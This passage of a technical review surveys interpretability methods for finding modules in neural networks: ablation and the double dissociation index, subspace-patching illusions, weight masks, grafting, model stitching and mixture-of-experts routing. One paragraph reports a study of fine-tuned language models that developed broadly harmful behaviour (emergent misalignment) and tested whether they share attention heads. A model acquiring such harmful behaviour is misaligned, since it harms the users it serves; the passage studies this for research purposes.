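For recurrent networks, Q is trained together with two linear readouts. One must produce the right answers to task A from z<sub>A</sub> alone, and the other must produce the right answers to task B from z<sub>B</sub> alone. The loss rewards each block for being sufficient for its own task but not for excluding the other task, so the ablation afterwards is a real test. It isn't completely independent, because the damage that removing each block does to its own task is estimated every 100 rounds of training, and the version with the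 highest estimate is kept.

They summarise the ablations in a double dissociation index:

DDI = max(min(s<sub>1</sub>, s<sub>2</sub>) − max(c<sub>1</sub>, c<sub>2</sub>), 0)

Here s<sub>1</sub> and s<sub>2</sub> are the accuracy losses on the intended tasks, and c<sub>1</sub> and c<sub>2</sub> are the losses on the tasks that should have been unaffected. The index uses the smaller intended loss and the larger unintended one, so a strong effect can't make up for a weak one. A score of zero can mean that the ablations did nothing, or that they harmed an unintended task as much as the intended one.

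### Recurrent networks with mixed neurons

Two earlier findings prompted this work. Yang and colleagues (2019) trained recurrent networks on many short tasks of the kind used in neuroscience experiments, and asked how much each neuron's activity varies during each task. For tasks A and B, they computed

FTV = (Var<sub>A</sub> − Var<sub>B</sub>) / (Var<sub>A</sub> + Var<sub>B</sub>)

which is 1 for a neuron that varies only during A and −1 for one that varies only during B. In networks with the softplus function, whose outputs are always positive, the neurons formed clusters, and removing a cluster had selective effects. Networks with the tanh function, whose outputs run from −1 to 1, had no such clusters. Driscoll and colleagues (2024) described these networks in terms of dynamical motifs, patterns in how activity evolves that several tasks share, and suggested that their functional structure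 doesn't line up with single neurons.

Saha and colleagues trained networks of 256 neurons on 11 tasks and compared two tasks that need different computations. In one, the network responds in the direction opposite to a stimulus. In the other, it responds towards the stronger of two stimuli. In networks with softplus activation, 74 per cent of neurons had an FTV above 0.5 or below −0.5, which means their activity varied at least three times as much for one task as for the other. In networks with tanh activation, 30 per cent did.

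| How they chose the two blocks | DDI, softplus | DDI, tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Whole neurons, ranked by FTV | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Invertible matrix | 0.70 | 0.47 |

Searching for a better set of whole neurons raised the tanh figure only to 0.08. A response counts as correct if it falls within 36 degrees of the target, so random responses would be correct a fifth of the time and the index can't go much above 0.8. The softplus networks are therefore close to the limit, while in the tanh networks the functions are clearly but only partly separate.

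The figures for invertible matrices are somewhat optimistic, because they are the highest across the block sizes and distortion limits that Saha and colleagues tried. The search also doesn't always find the best matrix. In the softplus networks, the invertible search scored slightly lower than rotation, even though it includes every rotation.

Tasks with shared computations did not separate. The comparison task did not separate from a version with a delay between the stimuli, or from a version with distracting stimuli to ignore. Even at the most favourable settings, the index was about 0.05 in softplus networks and 0.00 in tanh networks. Shared motifs would produce this result, since removing the machinery for comparing stimuli should harm every task that compares stimuli. When the method does find separate parts, they are better described as serving different computations than as serving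 different tasks.

A second experiment used a task from Mante and colleagues (2013), in which a network receives noisy evidence about motion and colour and has to report whichever one a context signal indicates. Neither whole neurons nor rotations separated the two functions in ten tanh networks, but invertible matrices did:

| Ablated | Accuracy on motion | Accuracy on colour |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87% | 87% |
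| Motion block | 51% | 84% |
| Colour block | 85% | 56% |
| Everything outside the two blocks | 72% | 72% |

These averages give an index of about 0.28. Chance accuracy is 50%, so the maximum is only about 0.37. Removing the motion block reduces the network's accuracy on motion nearly to chance. The last row shows that both functions also depend on parts of the network outside their blocks, so although each block has causal specificity, neither is a self-contained mechanism.

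The same networks again show that decodability is weak evidence of function. Saha and colleagues found one direction for motion and one for colour that each predicted the strength of the evidence well, with an R² of about 0.77. Removing either direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The full effect required removing blocks of about 15 dimensions.

### Images and sentences

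Saha and colleagues also applied the method to trained vision and language models. They tested which images or sentences lie close together in each subspace, so the results concern selectivity rather than causal specificity. In their abstract they describe the results as dissociations under ablation, but they did not remove a subspace from these models and measure what the models could no longer do. They leave behavioural tests to future work.

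For the vision models, they redrew each of 800 photographs in 800 artistic styles. They trained one block to place images of the same scene in different styles close together, and the other to place images of different scenes in the same style close together. The test set contained 100 new scenes, each in 100 new styles. For each test image, they retrieved the 99 nearest neighbours in each block and counted how many shared its scene or its style.

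In the language models, one block had to group paraphrases together, and the other had to group sentences that shared a grammatical structure but used different words. The table shows the intended block's rate of retrieving a match divided by the other block's rate. The language figures are calculated from the reported scores for the single nearest neighbour.

| Model and property | Permutation | Rotation | Invertible matrix |
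|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-Base (vision), style | 1.1 | 7.2 | 16.1 |
| Swin-Base, content | 1.0 | 2.6 | 5.3 |
| GPT-2 XL (language), grammar | 1.0 | 6.5 | 18.2 |
| GPT-2 XL, meaning | 1.0 | 1.9 | 4.7 |

Subspaces differ a great deal in what they retrieve, while sets of whole neurons barely differ. Most of the other vision models gave similar results, but the ResNet family had ratios below about 1.5 even for invertible matrices. The result for meaning is harder to interpret than the one for grammar, because paraphrases often share words with the original sentence, so a block could match them partly by vocabulary.

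This is useful evidence about how information is arranged, and it is compatible with the separate sets of neurons that Han and colleagues found in language models. Grammar and meaning are different from the four broad abilities in their study, and a retrieval test may miss neurons that strongly affect the output.

### Could a flexible search find modules anywhere?

An invertible matrix for 256 neurons has 65,536 adjustable entries. With so much freedom, the search might create a separation instead of discovering one. Saha and colleagues ran several controls to check for this, and the results were mostly reassuring.

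For each of the ten motion-and-colour networks, the trained matrix was compared with 100 random ones that stretched activity by the same amounts but in random directions. The random matrices had an average index of 0.0009, and the trained ones 0.26. Training with shuffled answers gave an index of 0.01. In Swin-Base, random labels for content and style brought the retrieval ratios down to about 1.

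Any trained matrix should easily outperform random ones. Shuffling the target answers is a stricter test because the search stays the same, but it also destroys any relation between activity and answer. It therefore shows that the search doesn't succeed by memorising noise, but not whether the search would separate two kinds of information that the activity contains and the network doesn't use.

The failures on related tasks are more informative because the labels there were genuine. Another more informative test is Saha and colleagues' attempt to separate the exact content of a digit image from the digit's identity. The content determines the digit, so a clean separation is impossible, and their method did not find one.

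They did not test untrained networks. A network with random weights still carries information from its inputs, and Béna and Goodman could read digits from modules whose recurrent weights were random. In the motion-and-colour task, the two kinds of evidence also enter through separate inputs. Training only a readout on a random recurrent network, then searching the network for motion and colour blocks, would show how much of the separation comes from learning.

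Related research suggests that restricting the maps to linear ones matters a great deal. Causal abstraction is a framework for testing whether a network implements a given algorithm. Researchers map the network's activations to the algorithm's variables, then check whether changing an activation has the effect that changing the matching variable would have. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses a theorem that, under minimal conditions, every network implements every algorithm if the map is unrestricted. Roughly, the conditions are that the network solves the task, is large enough for the algorithm to fit, and loses little information between layers.

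*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) reports that, in practice, sufficiently complex non-linear maps reached near-perfect alignment with an algorithm even in models that couldn't do the task. Linear maps came close only in the fully trained model, and their alignment rose during training along with the model's performance. Because a search limited to linear maps can fail, its successes are informative. But limiting the search to linear maps assumes that networks store what they use in linear form, and the same paper notes that causal abstraction methods have sometimes scored above chance on random models. It recommends checking whether a map still works on data outside its training set.

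### Directions that work without being used

A linear search can also mislead when it looks for a direction that changes the output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a small network that turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs their sum weighted by 0, 2 and 1. The output is x, and all of it comes through the third value. The first value varies but doesn't affect the output, so they call it disconnected. The second would affect the output but is always zero, so they call it dormant.

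Now take the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which mixes the first two values. Patching along a direction v means giving the activity h the position along v that it would have on another input, h′:

h<sub>patched</sub> = h + (v·h′ − v·h)v

If the input is 1 and the patch is taken from an input of 5, the hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output changes from 1 to 5. The output changes because variation in the disconnected value has activated the dormant one, but the effect is exactly what one would expect if the patched direction carried x.

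Ablation has the same weakness. Setting the activity along this direction to zero changes (1, 0, 1) to (0.5, −0.5, 1), and the output falls from 1 to 0. But setting the first two neurons to zero leaves the output at 1, so the damage is spoofing. A warning sign is that removing or patching one direction has a larger effect than doing the same to a whole component that contains it.

Makelov and colleagues found this sign in GPT-2 small on the IOI task, where the model must know whether the repeated name came first or second. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to find a direction that has the intended effect when patched, and tested each direction on new names and sentence templates. They searched the hidden neurons of one feed-forward block and also the residual stream, the vector that each layer reads and updates.

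| What they patched | Direction in the feed-forward block | Direction in the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole block or stream | −8% | 123.6% |

The percentages measure how far the patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. At 100 per cent the preference is gone, and above that the model prefers the wrong name on average. The feed-forward direction loses most of its effect without the part that can't affect later layers, and patching the whole block slightly strengthens the preference for the right name. The residual-stream direction passes both checks.

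Many such directions can exist because the feed-forward block projects 3,072 activations down to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues found an effective direction after replacing the block's weights with random ones, and its effect was stronger than that of the original direction. This control showed that the search could find an effective direction even in a block that had learned nothing. Saha and colleagues' work lacks a control of this kind.

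They found similar directions for facts in the larger GPT-2 XL. Patching one could, for example, make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They also showed that patching one direction is closely related to ROME, a method that edits a fact by making a small change to one layer's weights. This would explain why earlier work found that such edits succeed even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence of where a fact is stored.

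In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the inventors of DAS, reject the word "illusion". They argue that activity naturally varies in directions that later layers ignore, so even a direction the network uses will often have a disconnected part.

They make the point with the toy network. Its third hidden value carries x, but the direction (0, 0, 1) has a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8). Using only the remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2), they get an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the check rejects a direction that both sides consider faithful. The output is 1.8 only if the remainder keeps its shortened length. Scaled to length 1, as the patching formula requires, the remainder gives the full output of 5, but then the misleading direction also passes because its remainder lies along the same line. Either way, the check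 doesn't distinguish the two directions in this network. This result doesn't carry over directly to GPT-2, where the readable part of the block has hundreds of dimensions instead of one.

Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are partly about what counts as success. The feed-forward direction made GPT-2 switch to the wrong name on only 4.2 per cent of prompts, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually contribute to one signal, so a component that shifts the preference by nearly half is important even if it rarely changes the answer alone. Wu and colleagues have a stronger case against the experiments on facts, because each direction was trained and tested on the same single pair of facts and may only have learned to produce one particular answer.

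The two groups agree on more than the dispute suggests. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, a direction in the residual stream switched the answer about 70 per cent of the time, and one in the feed-forward block about 4 per cent. They also found that the information about name position fits into one direction but not into one attention head. In the layer where this information mainly emerges, no single head had any effect. The two heads that earlier work had singled out together switched the answer less than 20 per cent of the time, compared with about 48 per cent for the layer's full attention output.

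Researchers still disagree about whether an explanation should cover only the pathways a network uses on ordinary inputs, or also those that an intervention can activate. The narrower standard is more appropriate for claims about modules, because a module is supposed to do a job in the network as it normally runs.

Makelov and colleagues recommend searching for subspaces at bottlenecks such as the residual stream, where activity can't bypass the patch, and checking the result in other ways. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) follows their advice to search at bottlenecks, and chooses subspaces that share as little information with each other as possible, instead of those with the largest effect when patched. This should exclude misleading subspaces, because a disconnected direction that varies with a feature shares information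 with the direction that carries that feature.

The recurrent networks of Saha and colleagues also have a bottleneck, because the hidden state they ablated carries all the information from one step to the next. Their double dissociations are therefore less vulnerable to this problem than a search inside a feed-forward block would be. But setting part of the hidden state to zero may still put the network in a state it never normally reaches.

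### Looking for separate parts in the weights

Subspaces of activity show where a network holds information, but not which weights process it. Two quantities could occupy separate directions while the same weights process both. Parameter decomposition therefore looks for separable parts in the weights. Braun and colleagues describe one version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025).

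The method treats all N parameters of a trained network as one vector θ, and looks for components P<sub>1</sub> to P<sub>C</sub> that add up to it. Each component is also a vector of N numbers, so it can include a share of any weight in any layer. For example, a weight of 0.7 could contribute 0.5 to one component and 0.2 to another. Clustering neurons in a graph, by contrast, assigns each neuron to one group.

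The two-neuron example from the start of this section shows the idea. If a and b are the inputs, the weights into the two neurons form a matrix that splits into two parts:

| | Weight from a | Weight from b |
|---|---|---|
| Component for a | 1/√2 to both neurons | 0 |
| Component for b | 0 | 1/√2 to neuron 1, −1/√2 to neuron 2 |

Subtracting the first component from the weights removes a and leaves b intact, even though both components involve both neurons.

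Requiring the components to add up to the original weights isn't enough to identify them, because the first can be any vector if the second is whatever is left. Braun and colleagues therefore define a network's mechanisms as the components that give the shortest total description of its behaviour on each input, over the training data. A good decomposition needs only a few simple components for any one input. The method uses attribution to estimate which components are active on an input, much as attribution patching does for neurons.

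In the example, an input with b equal to zero needs only the component for a, so splitting the weights shortens the description for that input. If a and b always occurred together, every input would need both components, and the split would save little or nothing. The parts this method identifies therefore depend on the data as well as the network, and it may assign two functions to one component if they always occur together in the data.

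## Does a component keep its function when it is reused or moved?

Researchers ablate a component in the network where they found it, usually on the kind of input they used to find it. In a transfer test, they use the component for a new task, put it into another network or run it on its own.

### Four transfer tests

| Test | What a pass shows | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| See whether another task in the same network uses the same weights | The component does something both tasks need | A random component of equal size |
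| Train only the component on a new task | Changing these weights is enough to learn the task | Training a random component of equal size, and training the full model |
| Transplant the component into another network | It can work with what another network supplies | A random component, and the same component retrained in its new place |
| Run the component alone | It can do the job without the rest | The full model, and the same search in an untrained network |

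A random component serves as a control here, as it does in ablation. Retraining a component keeps its position but replaces its learned values, so if the retrained version does equally well, the values may not matter much. The full model is the benchmark, so a component that scores 80 per cent alone has kept almost all of the performance if the full model scores 82, but much less if the full model scores 99.

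The untrained network matters because researchers usually find a component by searching through subsets of weights, and such a search can produce a working network from random weights if there are enough of them.

### A component that passes ablation and fails transfer

Suppose network A takes a digit n and outputs its double and whether n is odd. It stores the digit as an activation equal to n, and a component D doubles that activation. Network B computes the same two outputs but stores every number with 3 added, so it stores 4 as an activation of 7.

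| Experiment | Doubling | Odd or even |
|---|---|---|
| Network A, intact | 100% | 100% |
| Network A, D's output set to zero | 10% | 100% |
| Network B, with D in place of its own doubler | 0% | 100% |
| The same, with 3 subtracted before D and added after it | 100% | 100% |

After D is ablated, only the double of 0 is still right, which suggests that D is a doubling module. In network B, D receives n + 3 and returns 2n + 6. Network B subtracts 3 to read the answer and gets 2n + 3 instead of 2n, which is wrong for every digit. D still doubles its input, but only network A represents numbers in a way that makes doubling useful. A failed transplant is therefore weak evidence that a component has no function.

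The translator in the last row has to be simple, because one that could also multiply would do the doubling itself. D could then be replaced with a component that merely passes on its input, and the score would still be 100 per cent. With the translator used here, that replacement gets only the double of 0 right.

### Networks that learn addition twice

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, looked for components made of single weights, because two functions can use the same neurons through different connections. Their method has five steps:

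1. Train a network on the whole task and freeze its weights.
2. Give each weight w<sub>i</sub> an adjustable number l<sub>i</sub>, and keep the weight with probability σ(l<sub>i</sub>), where σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. These probabilities start at 0.9.
3. Draw a 0 or a 1 for each weight from these probabilities, multiply the weights by the draws, and run the network on one target function, such as addition.
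4. Adjust the numbers l<sub>i</sub> to reduce the error plus a penalty, α Σ l<sub>i</sub>, which lowers the probability of keeping any weight the function doesn't need.
5. Keep the weights whose probability ends above 0.5.

Rounding to 0 or 1 has no useful gradient, so the method ignores the rounding when it computes how to adjust l<sub>i</sub>. The mask contains only zeros and ones because fractions could rescale the weights and change what the network computes.

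Csordás and colleagues then tested for two properties. A network has P<sub>specialize</sub> if it uses different weights for very different functions. It has P<sub>reuse</sub> if it uses the same weights each time it performs the same function.

To test specialisation, they trained networks to add or multiply two numbers and give the last two digits of the result. Both operations used the same inputs and outputs, and an extra input specified the operation. In a feed-forward network, the weights kept for addition scored 100 per cent on addition and 0 on multiplication, and those kept for multiplication scored 100 per cent on multiplication and 1 on addition. The two sets shared more weights in the input and output layers than in the layers between them.

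The ablation results were less clear-cut. Removing the addition weights left accuracy at 13 per cent on addition and 69 per cent on multiplication. Removing the multiplication weights, however, left accuracy low on both operations, at 17 per cent on multiplication and 20 per cent on addition. In an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, removing either set left accuracy at 6 per cent or less on both. The networks specialise to some degree, but both operations also need some of the same weights.

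In one test of reuse, networks received four numbers and had to compute a + b and c + d. Each sum had its own inputs and outputs, but a network could use the same adder for both. The table shows accuracy, where guessing would score 1 per cent.

| Weights kept | Feed-forward: a + b | Feed-forward: c + d | LSTM: a + b | LSTM: c + d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those for a + b | 100% | 1% | 100% | 1% |
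| All except those for a + b | 20% | 94% | 2% | 100% |
| Those for c + d | 1% | 100% | 1% | 100% |
| All except those for c + d | 92% | 21% | 99% | 2% |

The networks had learned addition separately for each pair of numbers. The feed-forward network handled one pair at a time, so it could have used the same weights for both, and an LSTM that received one pair at a time gave similar results. The two copies of the same function also show a near-perfect double dissociation. They differ only in where their numbers come from, but someone who saw only the ablation results might conclude that they do different things.

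To check that their method could detect sharing, Csordás and colleagues copied one pair's input and output weights to the other pair, so that the hidden layers had no information about which pair was in use. The masks then showed almost complete sharing in those layers. They also masked only some layers, to check that masking didn't create new functions. Accuracy usually fell only slightly, although it fell more in one very large network. A mask may still find only one of several sets of weights that can do the task. When they removed one sum's hidden weights but left the input and output layers whole, accuracy on both sums stayed at about 90 per cent.

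In another experiment, a network learned to recognise handwritten digits whose pixels were shuffled differently for each task. A new first layer could undo each shuffle, leaving the rest of the network unchanged. The researchers reset the first layer for every task to make this easy, but tasks still shared less than 20 per cent of their weights while unused weights were available. Sharing rose considerably when the masks were initially biased strongly towards old weights.

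The central finding is that many networks develop specialised components but do not reuse them. Csordás and colleagues suggest that this happens because routing is hard. To use one adder twice, a network must deliver c and d to it in the same form as a and b, then send the result to a different output. The weights that carry numbers also transform them, so each route tends to encode numbers in its own way. D failed because of the same problem, but here it occurs inside a single network.

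An LSTM and a transformer that turned commands such as "jump twice" into actions showed the same lack of reuse. Both had learned every kind of command. The researchers then trained a mask to find the weights needed for a subset in which "jump" appeared only by itself, while words such as "twice" appeared with other verbs. Those weights did badly on the missing combinations, such as "jump twice", so the networks must have used additional weights for combinations that follow the same rules.

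Image classifiers also had weights that mattered mostly for one class. Removing them reduced performance on that class by 40 to 60 per cent in a small convolutional network and by nearly 100 per cent in a much deeper one, with little effect on other classes. Hod and colleagues had found no such specificity when they ablated clusters of whole neurons, so grouping weights instead of neurons can reveal more specific components.

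### Running the steps of a task alone

*Break It Down* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023) used masks to look for separate steps within one task. Each network received four pictures and had to pick the odd one out. In three of them, one shape was inside another and touching it, while the fourth broke this rule. A network could check "inside" and "touching" separately, or learn a single template for the combination.

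Lepori and colleagues trained a mask for each condition and ran the selected weights alone. The "inside" component should do better when the odd picture breaks the "inside" condition than when it breaks the "touching" condition. The network without that component should show the opposite pattern. If the network used a single template, neither test would show a difference.

Lepori and colleagues tested convolutional image networks, and also BERT-Small, a language model with four hidden layers, on a similar task involving grammatical agreement. The results generally went in the expected direction, but separation was often incomplete. In networks that judged contact and number, a small component handled contact, while the weights for number were more spread out. They also ran their search on randomly initialised networks as a control. Three of their results, including the one for number, did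 not differ significantly from the control, so the pattern alone would have been misleading in those cases.

Starting from pretrained weights made the separation more consistent on all the language tasks but did not help the image networks. This may be because BERT-Small was pretrained on a large amount of ordinary text, while the image networks were pretrained only on data from the experiment. The researchers could also leave the early layers whole and mask only the later ones, in which case the component was not entirely alone, since it still received its usual input. Passing this test shows that a component can do its step without much of the network, but not that it would work in another task.

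### Attention heads shared by two tasks

A transformer layer reuses the same weights at every position in the text. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) examines whether GPT-2 medium also reuses attention heads across two tasks. In IOI, the model must complete a sentence with the name that has appeared only once. In the other task, it must give the colour of one object from a list, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter.

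Of the 32 most important heads across the two tasks, 25 were used in both. IOI also used three inhibition heads, which steer later heads away from the repeated name, and one head that directly lowers that name's score. The colour task instead used three heads that gather information about the object being asked about. GPT-2 medium has 384 attention heads, so random sets of 29 and 28 heads, the sizes used for IOI and the colour task, would share only about two. Not all tasks overlap this much, since a circuit for judging which number is greater shares almost nothing with the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small.

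GPT-2 medium answered 49.6 per cent of the colour questions correctly. When Merullo and colleagues forced the four heads used only in IOI to attend to the wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7 per cent. The intervention itself marked which colours were wrong, so the gain doesn't show that the model could nearly do the task already. The change in later heads, which the researchers had not altered, is better evidence of reuse, because those heads then attended less to the wrong colours, just as they attend less to repeated names in IOI.

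Two tasks may also share heads only because they require the same form of answer. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) found partial reuse of heads between symbolic and natural-language problems, but both kinds of problem required a yes-or-no answer. The shared heads could therefore combine evidence in both cases, or merely help to produce "yes" or "no".

### Grafting a fine-tuned skill

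Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a narrower task. Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, looked for the weights that hold the resulting skill. They fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa on 13 tasks, and for each task they copied a few of the new weights into the original model:

θ<sub>graft</sub> = γ ⊙ θ<sub>fine-tuned</sub> + (1 − γ) ⊙ θ<sub>pretrained</sub>

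θ stands for all the weights, γ is a mask of zeros and ones, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The grafted model has the fine-tuned value wherever the mask is 1 and the original value elsewhere.

Grafting fewer than 8,500 weights, or 0.01 per cent of the model's total, recovered at least 95 per cent of the fine-tuned accuracy when the model had enough training examples. On a test of whether a sentence answers a question, the graft scored 84.7 per cent and the fully fine-tuned model 88.0. Guessing would score 50, so the graft kept about 91 per cent of the fine-tuned model's advantage over chance. Grafts of the same size did much worse when they used randomly chosen weights or the weights that fine-tuning had changed most.

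Retraining the same 0.01 per cent of weights from their original values gave 87.4 per cent, slightly better than the graft. But on a different data set of sentence pairs, the graft scored 80.1 per cent and the retrained version 66.4 per cent. Knowing which weights to train was enough to learn the first task, but the values from full fine-tuning transferred better.

When Panigrahi and colleagues set the other weights to zero instead of their pretrained values, the grafted weights couldn't do the task without retraining, even when they made up 90 per cent of the model. The graft is therefore a small adjustment to abilities the pretrained model already has. Whether a small graft existed also depended on the training method. Fine-tuning on one task with AdamW, a common optimiser, produced no small graft that worked unless the researchers added a penalty on changes to the weights.

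Panigrahi and colleagues also fine-tuned one model on eight tasks at once and found a separate graft for each. The grafts overlapped little, and each mainly helped its own task and a few related ones. Transfer between related tasks could go only one way. For example, two tasks tested whether sentences mean the same thing, and the graft for the first helped with the second, but the graft for the second didn't help with the first.

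### Stitching two networks together

In model stitching, researchers run the first layers of one network, pass the result through a translator, and feed it into the later layers of another network. They train the translator and keep both networks frozen. In symbols, the stitched network is

h = g<sub>>j</sub> ∘ T ∘ f<sub>≤i</sub>

where f<sub>≤i</sub> is the first network up to layer i, T is the translator and g<sub>>j</sub> is the second network after layer j. As *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) explains, researchers usually restrict T to affine maps, which multiply the activations by a matrix and add a constant vector. The doubling example shows that even an affine translator can sometimes do the work itself.

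The translator's training goal also matters. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) compares training the translator to make the stitched network give the right answers with training it to reproduce the second network's usual activations. If only right answers are rewarded, the translator can learn to produce any input that makes the second network give them. *Model Alignment Search* (2025) shows that it can even use directions that don't affect the first network's own behaviour. These resemble the disconnected directions in the dispute over subspaces, so a successful stitch doesn't prove that both networks use the same information.

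Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) trained affine translators to match activations between smaller and larger models of the same family (*Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*). The table shows next-token prediction error (lower is better).

| Smaller and larger model | Smaller alone | Larger alone | Start in smaller, finish in larger | Start in larger, finish in smaller |
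|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

The first stitched GPT-2 model does about as well as the smaller model alone, so the larger model's later layers can use the translated activations. The Gemma models match much less closely. An error of 2.36 is equivalent to choosing among about 11 equally likely tokens, and an error of 3.28 among about 27. Chen and colleagues also moved single directions that make a model answer in a particular language. These worked well in the larger Gemma model for some languages and badly for others.

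The paired models were trained on the same data, which may explain much of the success. *Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) reports that affine maps between independently trained language models work only in the last one or two layers. It attributes this to the models representing output in similar ways, not to shared reasoning.

### Transplants between language models

Transplants without a translator seem to work best between closely related models. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) studied a stage of training at which models do worse than chance on one task. Copying one attention head's weights from a later checkpoint into the same position in an earlier one closed 35, 68 and 41 per cent of the gap between the two checkpoints, in models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. The head had to compute its output from the earlier model's activations, so this tests whether its weights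 work in that model.

Moving a component's output is an easier test than moving its weights. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compared versions of one model that had developed broader harmful behaviour after fine-tuning on medicine, finance or sport. It replaced the outputs of three attention heads in one version with the outputs of the same heads in another. This recovered between 59 and 119 per cent of the heads' original effect, measured against replacing them with the base model's heads. As a control, putting a version's own outputs back changed nothing. These versions evidently encode the heads' outputs in similar ways, but the donor version had already computed those outputs, so the result doesn't show that the weights would work in another version.

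*Beyond Learning* (2026) makes the stronger claim that moving a small set of modules between models of the same design can restore performance on a task while preserving most other abilities. One proposed use is to undo damage from later training by taking modules from an earlier version of the same model.

*Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) found a very different result when it moved single blocks from a model trained on children's stories into models trained on code. It measured how well the receiving model's activations predicted recordings of human brain activity. Only two of 360 comparisons showed a significant change, and those two were in opposite directions. The paper warns that this can't show that single blocks do nothing, because each block received activations that were encoded and scaled differently from those it was trained on.

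### Do language-specific neurons help other languages?

If the neurons most active in one language formed a module for that language, strengthening or training them might help the model apply in Hindi what it had learned in English. Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, using Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Mistral Nemo (12 billion). They trained the models on tasks in English and tested them in Vietnamese, Hindi, Urdu and Chinese.

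First, they held each language's neurons at values typical of text in that language. With neurons chosen using LAPE in Llama 3.1, accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another went from 80.5 to 79.5 per cent in Vietnamese, from 75.0 to 75.2 in Hindi and from 70.0 to 70.4 in Urdu. On questions about a Chinese passage, the share of exactly correct answers fell from 56 to 10 per cent with the LAPE neurons, but rose to 61 per cent with neurons chosen using a different measure of activity. The two sets of neurons were largely different.

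Holding neurons at fixed values is partly an ablation. Mondal and colleagues also trained the neurons and again found no improvement, and training random neurons gave similar results. But they always trained the attention layers and the final classifier too, and these may have learned the task without the chosen neurons. The experiment therefore shows little about what language-specific neurons could learn on their own. *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models* (2025) also objects that the study used LoRA, which trains a small added matrix, instead of training the neurons' weights directly.

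Transfer between languages may also depend on different neurons. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) identifies neurons that move activations between language-specific regions and a region for meaning shared across languages. Some of these neurons serve only one language, but a search for language-specific neurons would miss the ones that serve several.

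## Are the experts in mixture-of-experts models modules?

The experts in a mixture-of-experts model are separate blocks by design, so researchers can delete one, or run the model with only a few, without first deciding where a component ends. Whether the experts also develop separate functions depends on training, because they usually learn from the same text.

*Half the Experts, All the Code* (2026) describes a typical recent design, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Each of its 40 layers has 256 experts. Eight of them process a given token, along with one shared expert that processes every token, so the model uses only about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for each token.

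### How a router picks experts

The router in most current models is a matrix P with one row per expert. For a token with vector h, the layer computes

g = Ph, p = softmax(g)

y = Σ<sub>i in top k</sub> p<sub>i</sub> E<sub>i</sub>(h) + Σ<sub>j</sub> S<sub>j</sub>(h)

Here g contains one score per expert, and softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one. The first sum covers only the k experts with the highest scores, which is why the method is called top-k routing. E<sub>i</sub>(h) is the output of expert i, and S<sub>j</sub>(h) is the output of shared expert j, if the layer has shared experts.

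Suppose a layer has four experts, k is 2, and a token's scores are 2, 1, 0 and −1. Softmax gives 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. The layer runs the first two experts, multiplies their outputs by 0.64 and 0.24, and adds the results. (Some models first rescale the two weights to sum to one, which gives 0.73 and 0.27.) The layer doesn't run the other two experts, so this token doesn't train them.

An expert that gets more tokens early in training can improve faster and attract still more, until a few experts do all the work. Designers usually prevent this with a load-balancing loss. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, which presents a model built to be modular, give the common form:

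L = n Σ<sub>i</sub> f<sub>i</sub> P<sub>i</sub>

where n is the number of experts, f<sub>i</sub> is the share of tokens that go to expert i, and P<sub>i</sub> is the average probability the router gives that expert. With four experts and one expert per token, L is 1 if the tokens and probabilities are spread evenly, and 4 if everything goes to a single expert.

### Why balancing works against specialisation by domain

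Suppose experts 1 and 2 split all the mathematics evenly, and experts 3 and 4 do the same with all the French. If a batch of training text is half mathematics and half French, each expert gets a quarter of the tokens and L is 1. If the batch is all mathematics, experts 1 and 2 get half each, and L is 4 × (½ × ½ + ½ × ½), or 2. Training can reduce this penalty only by sending some mathematics to the French experts.

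Batches of the second type are common because training systems split each large batch across many processors, and the standard implementation computes the balancing loss separately on each processor's few documents. Computing the loss over the whole batch removes most of the conflict, since a large batch contains many subjects.

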